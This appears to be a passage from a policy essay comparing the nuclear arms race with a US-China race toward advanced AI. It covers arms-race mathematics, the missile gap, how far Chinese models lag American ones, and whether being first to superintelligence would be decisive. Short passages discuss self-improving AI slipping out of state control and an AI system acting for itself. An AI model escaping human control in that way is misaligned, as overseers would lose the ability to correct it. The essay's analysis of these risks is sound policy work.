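| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000–37,000 |
| 2000 | 10,600 | 12,000–21,000 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 |

The American government has declassified most of its stockpile figures. The Soviet figures are outsiders' estimates, and the ranges for 1990 and 2000 depend partly on whether the estimator includes retired warheads. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the contents of storage bunkers. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than most Western analysts had believed.

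Even with nuclear weapons, which side seemed ahead depended on what the speaker feared. In 1960, when fear of the missile gap was strongest, the United States had more than eleven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. This did not reassure people who worried about a surprise attack, because the United States relied mainly on bombers to deliver its long-range weapons, and an attack might destroy the bombers on the ground. In the 1970s, American negotiators pointed to the greater size of Soviet missiles, while Soviet negotiators pointed to the larger number of American warheads mounted on missiles.

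### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, wrote the standard mathematical description of an arms race. Let *x* be one country's arms spending and *y* its rival's. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a country's spending is changing. In the first equation, *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, *a* measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* measures its standing grievance, which would make it arm even if its rival had no arms. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* measure the same things for the other country.

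Suppose the second country permanently raises its spending by 1. The first raises its own spending by k/a, the point at which the extra burden balances the extra fear. The second then responds with a further rise of l/b times that amount, or kl/ab. If ab is greater than kl, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and the build-up settles, with the first country spending (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If kl is greater, each round is larger than the last and spending grows without limit.

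If two countries each have a reaction of 1, a burden of 2 and a grievance of 10, and each starts by spending 4, each begins raising its spending at a rate of 4 − 8 + 10 = 6 a year. When both spend 10, the rate is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0, so spending settles there. If reaction is instead 2 and burden is 1, spending starts to grow at 8 − 4 + 10 = 14 a year, and by the time both spend 10 it is growing at 20 a year.

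| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction 1, burden 2 | 4 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Reaction 2, burden 1 | 4 | 28 | 93 | 271 |

In the second case, a little goodwill can have a large effect. If the grievance changes from 10 to −10, two countries that each spend 8 will begin to disarm, since 16 − 8 − 10 = −2, but two that each spend 12 will begin to arm, since 24 − 12 − 10 = 2.

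Richardson's equations assume that each country knows what the other is spending. In the Cold War each side had only an estimate. If both countries in the first case believe that the rival spends twice what it really does, each reacts as though its *k* or *l* were 2. Then *kl* and *ab* both equal 4, and spending rises by 10 a year forever. If both overestimate threefold, spending rises faster and faster. Bad intelligence alone can therefore cause a race between two countries that would otherwise have settled peacefully.

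The equations describe real build-ups less well. Richardson fitted them closely to European military budgets before 1914, but he used only a few annual figures. When later researchers tried them on the Cold War, a country's previous budget often predicted its next one better than the rival's did. The stockpile figures also fit the theory poorly, since the American total fell after 1967 while the Soviet total more than tripled. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, complained that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut.

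### Pressures at home

Some historians and political scientists think the main causes of the build-up were domestic. On this view, the armed services, weapons makers and politicians seeking votes wanted more weapons for their own reasons and cited the rival as justification. Eisenhower, who had resisted the alarm over a missile gap, warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex" in his farewell address in January 1961.

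The missile gap fits this view well. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara agreed with White House aides that 450 Minutemen would do as well as 950, but still asked for 950 because it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Soviet leaders had similar troubles in the 1970s, when they could not choose between new ICBMs from two competing design bureaux and deployed both.

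The events of 1961 come close to a test of the two explanations. If American missile orders were a reaction to Soviet missiles, they should have fallen when the estimate of Soviet missiles fell, but they rose. Kennedy's planners could answer that the Soviet Union might still catch up and that missiles take years to build, but that explains keeping the existing orders better than enlarging them. Domestic politics, however, does not explain the timing of the build-ups well. Truman held military budgets down until the Soviet atomic test and the Korean War, and spending on missiles jumped after Sputnik. Soviet actions seem to have started the largest increases, and American politics seems to have kept them going after the original reason weakened.

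### Whether China is racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see a resemblance between lobbying by American technology companies and past rivalries, in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the related argument that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

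*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, documents who promoted the story. One of them summarised it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill requiring safety tests, on the grounds that it would let China take the lead.

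The stronger part of the case is about China itself, since a claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI applications through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 has one cautious phrase about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A state-led sprint would need to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted move to do so.

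Official Chinese warnings about the dangers of AI have meanwhile grown stronger. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), and the authorities issued a third version of their AI safety framework. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The essay does not call for slowing down, though, and it may be only the journal's own view. A warning also does not show that a government will hold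 back, since American officials have often described the dangers of AI while urging American companies to go faster.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea" for AI systems to improve their successors. Some commentators in China also describe a contest. Zhou Li wrote in September 2026 that the leading countries all treat AI as high ground to seize and compete fiercely for it.

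Transformer plays these ambitions down because Chinese companies spend far less. It compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. This comparison understates Chinese spending, because Zhipu is a start-up and much larger Chinese companies are also building AI. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. American companies still spend several times as much as Chinese ones.

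This is fairly good evidence that Beijing was not running a secret crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project by late 2026. It is not conclusive, since a newspaper reader in 1943 would have found no sign of the Manhattan Project either, though a state sprint to superintelligence would be harder to hide today because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chinese companies may still have ambitious aims, and a government that has treated AI as an ordinary industry could quickly change its mind if one of them came close to building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could itself cause that change, which would be the kind of reaction Richardson described, set off by a mistaken estimate of China's efforts.

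### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading proprietary models are American, so writers often treat the results as a measure of the gap between the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found an average lag of four months since January. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take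 a human expert. It put the lag at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The significance of a lag in months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. For open models the length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. The trends may well not hold, because followers can copy methods that the leaders had to discover, and this advantage shrinks as the gap closes.

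These figures are also an imperfect way to compare the two countries. Raschka's comparison includes an American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, and some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. Mozilla tested models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top on the index Mozilla used, a much bigger gap. None of the measurements covers models that a company has built but not released.

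The size of the gap also depends on the test. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in blind votes by users in late November 2026, the best Chinese model came 22nd overall but 9th at building web pages. Tests also go out of date. Once every strong model scores near the maximum on a test, the gap appears to have closed even if the leaders have moved on to harder work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides its history of the gap into eras and judges the first, from 2022 to 2024, by four tests that helped define the leading models of that time.

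### Why AI is harder to count

In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis argues that analysts could judge earlier arms races by counting battleships or missiles, whereas AI offers so many possible statistics that someone who selects them artfully can support any conclusion. Lewis overstates how simple the older races were, as the quarrels over warheads and missile size show, but he is right that a rival's progress in AI is harder to measure. Missiles had a physical location, so once Corona satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, the argument over how many it had was largely finished. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and its power supply, but not which model is running there or how capable it is.

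Outsiders can still make a rough estimate from the physical inputs. If they know how many advanced chips a country has, they can put an upper limit on the size of the model it could train, much as the electricity at Oak Ridge limited what the plants there could produce. The limit is loose because better methods get more out of the same chips. It is also only a measure of what the country could do, and analysts wrongly predicted a missile gap by assuming that the Soviet Union intended to build as many missiles as it could.

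People who say that a country is ahead in AI may also mean different things. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took winning to mean reaching AGI first. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Lewis prefers revenue and market share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Even within a single market, the leader depends on the measure. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese, but in mid-2025 closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue that models earned there.

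This creates a problem that Richardson's equations leave out. Washington might watch how widely other countries adopt Chinese models and conclude that it is losing, and Beijing might watch American spending on chips and conclude the same about itself. Both would be relying on accurate figures and would have a reason to speed up.

### An exercise with a Chinese moonshot

RAND, whose analysts had been among the firmest believers in the missile gap, has tested how Americans might react to news that China was rushing to build AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants acted as advisers preparing recommendations for the president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading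 American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

In both cases, the participants saw that they had to judge technical claims about whether AGI was plausible within a year and whether the company had what it said it had. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Many also favoured investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data.

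They made opposite recommendations from the same intelligence. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. People who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted the most aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

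In the exercise, the intelligence services reported that China had decided to sprint, and the participants mainly doubted whether the plan could work. In 1958 the Soviet missile programme was feasible, and the mistake was assuming that Moscow had chosen to carry it out. An adviser who wanted to avoid repeating that mistake would first ask how the agencies knew about the $200 billion decision and whether anyone had seen the money being spent.

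## What being first is worth

The case for racing to AGI depends heavily on how large an advantage its first owner would gain, as participants in RAND's exercise recognized. A small advantage would not justify a dangerous race. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, and it gained less from this monopoly than its leaders had hoped.

### Four years with the only bombs

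For most of that time the country had very few bombs. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces told General Groves that they wanted at least 123 and ideally 466, but he had enough material for only one or two. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* notes that official counts exist from 1946 on. They are lower than the figures in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, which the American environmental group NRDC compiled, but both series stay small until 1948.

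| End of year | Official count | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Even the lower figures overstate what the air force could have used at short notice. In early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled, and a crew of about forty needed two days to put one together.

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with over Eastern Europe. At a reception in London in September 1945, he told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if the stalling went on he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket", according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Molotov did not give way, and the London conference broke up without agreement. Soviet leaders had no reason to think Truman would start an atomic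 war over who governed Romania. By early 1948 communists governed Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

He might not have won such a war either. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and to kill as many as 2.7 million people. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to do much to slow its army's advance into Western Europe.

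The monopoly also failed to prevent the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western half of the city. Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but none of the planes sent to Britain could carry one. The Western allies supplied Berlin by air for eleven months until Stalin gave up. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, perhaps because Stalin feared where a war would lead.

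Historians disagree about how much the bomb had to do with Stalin's caution. *American Foreign Relations* treats the American nuclear monopoly as a futile strategy, and Gregg Herken argued in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that it gave Americans a false sense of security. Others think it deterred Stalin from direct challenges outside his own sphere. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), found that it made Stalin more careful about using force but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look intimidated. The timing of the Korean War somewhat supports the view that the monopoly restrained him. He refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949 and agreed to one in early 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. But by then Mao had also won in China and American troops had left South Korea, so the bomb may not have been what changed his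 mind.

Holloway's account seems to fit the record best. The nuclear monopoly probably helped the United States keep positions it already held, but gave it very little power to make the Soviet Union give anything up.

### How the monopoly ended

The first Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly. All Western military strategies against Soviet aggression had relied on that monopoly, according to Warren and Siracusa (2021) in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly*. Soviet engineers built the reactors and plants themselves but copied the American bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, had passed on detailed documents about implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also supplied parts of the design.

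In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) estimated that news of a secret breakthrough took roughly two months to two years to reach Moscow. British scientists finished the MAUD report in July 1941, and a Soviet agent sent a summary in September. American scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941, but Soviet physicists seem to have learned only in March 1943 that a reactor could make it for a bomb. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, which most of the spies did not want, and the Soviet Union was an ally for much of the period.

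Even so, Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only one to two years. By that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying. The United States had more than 400 bombs by the end of 1951, so its monopoly would have been most powerful in those extra years. Tighter secrecy would not have gained more than that because it could not hide the most valuable fact, that a bomb was possible. Governments had hesitated to spend heavily on a weapon that might prove impossible, but Hiroshima showed that it could be built, and Stalin expanded his programme at once.

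Attempts to hide smaller facts could backfire. In August 1945 Groves published an official account of the project so that scientists would know what they could and could not discuss. The first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Censors removed the sentence from the next printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem mattered.

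Knowledge was not enough to build a bomb, though. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain didn't have a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, because it gave the project less priority and fewer resources. The United States and Britain had also tried to control the world's uranium supply, and by the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. That slowed Soviet work, but low-grade ore is common, and the uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

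### The case that AI would be a bigger prize

Some writers think a lead in AI could be worth far more than the atomic monopoly was, even if it lasted only months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to become good enough to do AI research, which would improve them further. Eventually, billions of automated scientists would be inventing weapons day and night, and they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

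Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in weapons technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and, by his figures, 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers.

The reasoning comes down to a multiplication:

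gap in technology = lead in time × speed of progress

If technology progresses at ten times the usual rate, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A four-month lead, roughly the current gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models, would be worth a little over three years. Progress would have to be at least sixty times the usual rate for a four-month lead to match the gap in the Gulf War.

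*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that could come from being first. The smaller, "subnuclear dominance", might let its holder wreck a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon, for example, but the holder would still fear the rival's nuclear missiles. The larger, a "strategic monopoly", would remove that fear too. Only the larger is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

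Aschenbrenner also wants the lead because he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be overthrown, since robot soldiers would not mutiny. He also thinks a two-year lead would let a country spend six months making its systems safe without losing first place, which a two-month lead would not. Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan on both counts. They argue that an American monopoly could also serve a would-be dictator at home, and that China would have to do nothing while the United States pulled ahead and then accept American terms.

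### Whether research would speed up enough

The argument for a decisive advantage has several steps, and the first is that AI improves AI. Suppose a laboratory's first automated researchers take twelve months to design their successors, and each new generation takes half as long as the one before. The next generations take six months, three months and so on, so any number of them fit into two years. If the difficulty of each advance instead rises as fast as the researchers' ability, every generation takes twelve months and there is no intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on whether difficulty or ability grows faster, which nobody has measured because the systems do not yet exist.

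Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does AI research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, it would do the work of a million people, but they base their argument on a speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The lower figure makes sense because researchers also need chips and time to run experiments, and copying the researchers supplies neither. Many specialists find tenfold acceleration plausible. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

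Faster progress does not by itself produce a winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that racers often picture a single threshold beyond which an AI system dominates everything weaker. Dominance more likely depends on the size of the gap. If AI systems came in numbered levels, one at level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a state could stay in control of such rapidly improving systems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider losing control the likely result of a full-speed attempt. In that case no state would gain dominance, including the one that came first.

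### From inventions to weapons

Someone then has to turn the inventions into weapons. The American lead lost much of its value at this stage in the 1940s. The scientists knew how to make a bomb in 1945, but by 1948 the plants had made only about fifty.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, expects a similar delay with AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even if an AI system designed a brilliant swarm of drones, the army would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small production decisions among people who want different things, and then train its units to fight in a new way. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the robot factories. That may be right in the long run, but it makes the lead depend on robotics as well as AI research. Cyberattack is a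 better example for Aschenbrenner, since a hacking tool needs no factory. Fearon concedes that if one side could find every intrusion into its own networks and disable the other's communications, it could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

A country that is behind in AI can still threaten to destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would remove this protection. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

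Fearon thinks this very unlikely. A disarming attack would have to disable every submarine, truck, bomber and hidden cache at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. For example, if an attack has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and each works independently 99.9 per cent of the time, the attack works about 37 per cent of the time. Very good AI might make each step more reliable, but its owner could not check the estimated reliability without starting a nuclear war.

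Missile defence has a similar problem. In 2024, Israel and its allies stopped 99 per cent of some 300 Iranian missiles, which Aschenbrenner cites as a sign of what superior technology can do. If those missiles had been nuclear, the 1 per cent that got through would have destroyed about three cities.

The weaker state would also respond. It could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks or scatter decoys. In Fearon's example, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, along drug-trafficking routes. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could keep its missile submarines in Qinghai Lake. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences.

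As long as any such threat survives, a nuclear state cannot conquer another just by having a larger economy or a better army. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more. For example, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons, even though North Korea has a tiny economy. Fearon concludes that the fear of China getting AGI first does not justify extreme measures.

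Rendall and colleagues reply that even a false belief that a disarming attack could work can be dangerous, because a government that feared such an attack might fire early in a crisis. They also object to Fearon's remark that nobody can usefully define superintelligence because it is by hypothesis beyond our conception. They say that a threat that is hard to imagine need not be improbable, and that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

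The first reply is sound, and Fearon largely accepts it, since he too thinks mutual fear during a crisis is more dangerous than a planned first strike. But it shows that states might fight over a prize that was never there, not that the prize is any larger. The second reply is harder to weigh. Fearon says that if writers can credit AI with any power they like, then no policy makes sense, including racing, because nobody could trust even their own government with godlike powers. This is a fair answer to people who want to race, but it doesn't address the worry that an AI system might act for itself, on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

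Fearon's case is weaker on timing. Countermeasures work only if the threatened state has them ready before the attacker's new weapons are. Russia did not announce Poseidon until 2018, sixteen years after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. If a rival made decades of technological progress in a few years, the threatened state would not have that long to respond. But decoys and disconnected launch systems take much less time, and the attacker would have to overcome existing submarines from the start. It therefore looks very unlikely that a lead of months would be enough to defeat a large nuclear force. It is much less clear whether a lead of several years would be enough if progress were very fast. Non-nuclear states would have none of this protection, and the leader might dominate them much sooner.

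### Inventing and adopting

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the inventor gets most of the reward. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use and which keep improving for decades. The countries that rose on such technologies were often those that spread them through the whole economy, rather than those that made the most famous breakthroughs. They usually managed this by training many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States gained more overall by using machine tools across its industries. In the 1980s Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States kept its economic lead, partly because its businesses made wider use of computers.

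Ding and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe have applied the same reasoning to armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this work for the view that armed forces are unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into dominance, because military strength still depends mainly on having many important weapons.

On this view, coming second may be a sensible plan. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack on American laboratories would then harm China's interests by stopping the research it meant to exploit.

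The main objection to Ding is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Factories took some forty years to switch to electricity, partly because managers had to redesign buildings and learn new ways of working. An advanced AI system could perhaps redesign a factory itself. Ding's history is a good guide as long as people have to do the adopting, which on present evidence they will for at least the next few years. It is a poor guide to the world Aschenbrenner has in mind, in which machines do nearly all the work.

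### How a lead in AI leaks away

The American lead in atomic weapons lasted four years, even though the Soviet Union had excellent spies. AI developers reveal much more than the Manhattan Project did, a good deal of it by choice. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design now used in nearly all large language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and by late 2022 Google was behind. Within a year and a half, by Aschenbrenner's account, Google was a serious competitor again. He also notes that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download.

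A follower can also learn from a model that its owner keeps private, if the owner sells access to it. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own system to give similar answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list distillation among the reasons why catching up is easier than pushing ahead.

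A laboratory could stop these leaks by publishing nothing and selling nothing, but it would lose its revenue, and rivals could still steal its work. Aschenbrenner himself thinks American laboratories are so badly guarded that China could take their methods or their finished models. He warns in *Lock Down the Labs* that on the current course the leading Chinese AGI laboratories will be "in San Francisco and London". One widely used scale has five levels of security, and the highest would withstand the best-equipped state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, and think quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four.

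Theft would also be worth more than it was in the 1940s. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. A single theft could therefore wipe out an AI developer's lead, whereas atomic spying shortened the American lead by a year or two.

Leaks would do somewhat less damage to a lead if progress became explosive, which is also when the lead would be worth most. If a laboratory were moving at ten times the current speed, a model stolen two months ago would be as outdated as one stolen twenty months ago at today's pace. The thief could have the model work on improving itself, but a leader with more chips would probably stay ahead.

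AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that stopping theft by a determined state would take a level of security "never seen before", and compares the task to building Los Alamos, a town that appeared on no map. Secrets still leaked from Los Alamos. Ord expects AI secrets to leak at about the same rate, in two months to two years, even from a laboratory guarded as closely. A developer that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would then have almost no time for safety work, because its rivals would be just behind. He concludes that safety work has to proceed alongside capability work from the start.

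## Taking risks with one's own technology to stay ahead

A government or company that wants to stay ahead may take risks with a technology it does not fully understand. Manhattan Project scientists faced an extreme case in the summer of 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If it could, their first test might end human life, regardless of what Germany did.

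### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Teller was one of about eight theorists working with Oppenheimer at Berkeley. They worked partly on the idea of a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion makes light atoms fuse and release still more energy. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and nitrogen makes up most of the air, so Teller wondered whether an explosion might start a reaction that would spread from one layer of air to the next.

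Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord quotes Compton's later recollection that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing the other two. Teller then had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, work the problem out in detail.

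The fullest surviving version is a report that Konopinski, Teller and a colleague wrote in August 1946. It compares two rates. Hot nitrogen gains energy when its nuclei fuse. It loses energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. The physicists divided one rate by the other:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

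The reaction can spread only if the safety factor falls below 1. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they made the most dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. Even so, the safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures, and its minimum was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could have heated enough air to the temperature at which the margin was only 1.6. The helium nuclei that carry much of the energy travel about 57 metres through air, so a hot region with a smaller radius would lose its energy to the cold air around it. To heat a ball of air with that radius, a bomb would have had to fission about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first test bomb, in July 1945, fissioned about one kilogram. At most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in the right way, so the test bomb fell short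 by a factor of about 150 million.

The report still ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and the experiments were few. It dates from thirteen months after the test, though Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats that call as a doubt that the project overrode when it tested the bomb. Bethe said that during the test he worried only about whether a component he had helped to design would work, and that Enrico Fermi took bets on the end of the world as a joke. People further from the calculations were less sure. Compton, who by Bethe's account had not seen them, went on worrying. When white light filled the sky, James Conant, a senior government adviser, thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

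Ord more persuasively objects that wartime secrecy kept outside physicists from checking the work. The people who did check it wanted the bomb to succeed, and a handful of them effectively decided for everyone on Earth. He suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against testing and another to repeat the analysis from scratch.

### The figure of three in a million

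Many accounts say that the physicists put the chance of ignition at three in a million. The number goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Later writers have reported it in incompatible ways, with figures that differ by a factor of about ninety. Nautilus describes it as the limit Compton set, above which he would have stopped the project. Horgan says the physicists calculated a chance of slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, calls the story apocryphal and gives a ceiling of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million.

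Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all of ignition. The 1946 report supports Bethe, since it contains no probability. A safety factor is a ratio of two energy flows, so nobody could have derived three in a million from it. At most, the figure may be a limit that Compton mentioned to Buck seventeen years after the event.

Anyone deciding whether to test would still have needed to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious error, and that when it does, there is a 1% chance that the air would burn. The risk is then one in 100,000, about three times the limit in Buck's article, even though ignition is impossible according to the calculation.

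### Castle Bravo

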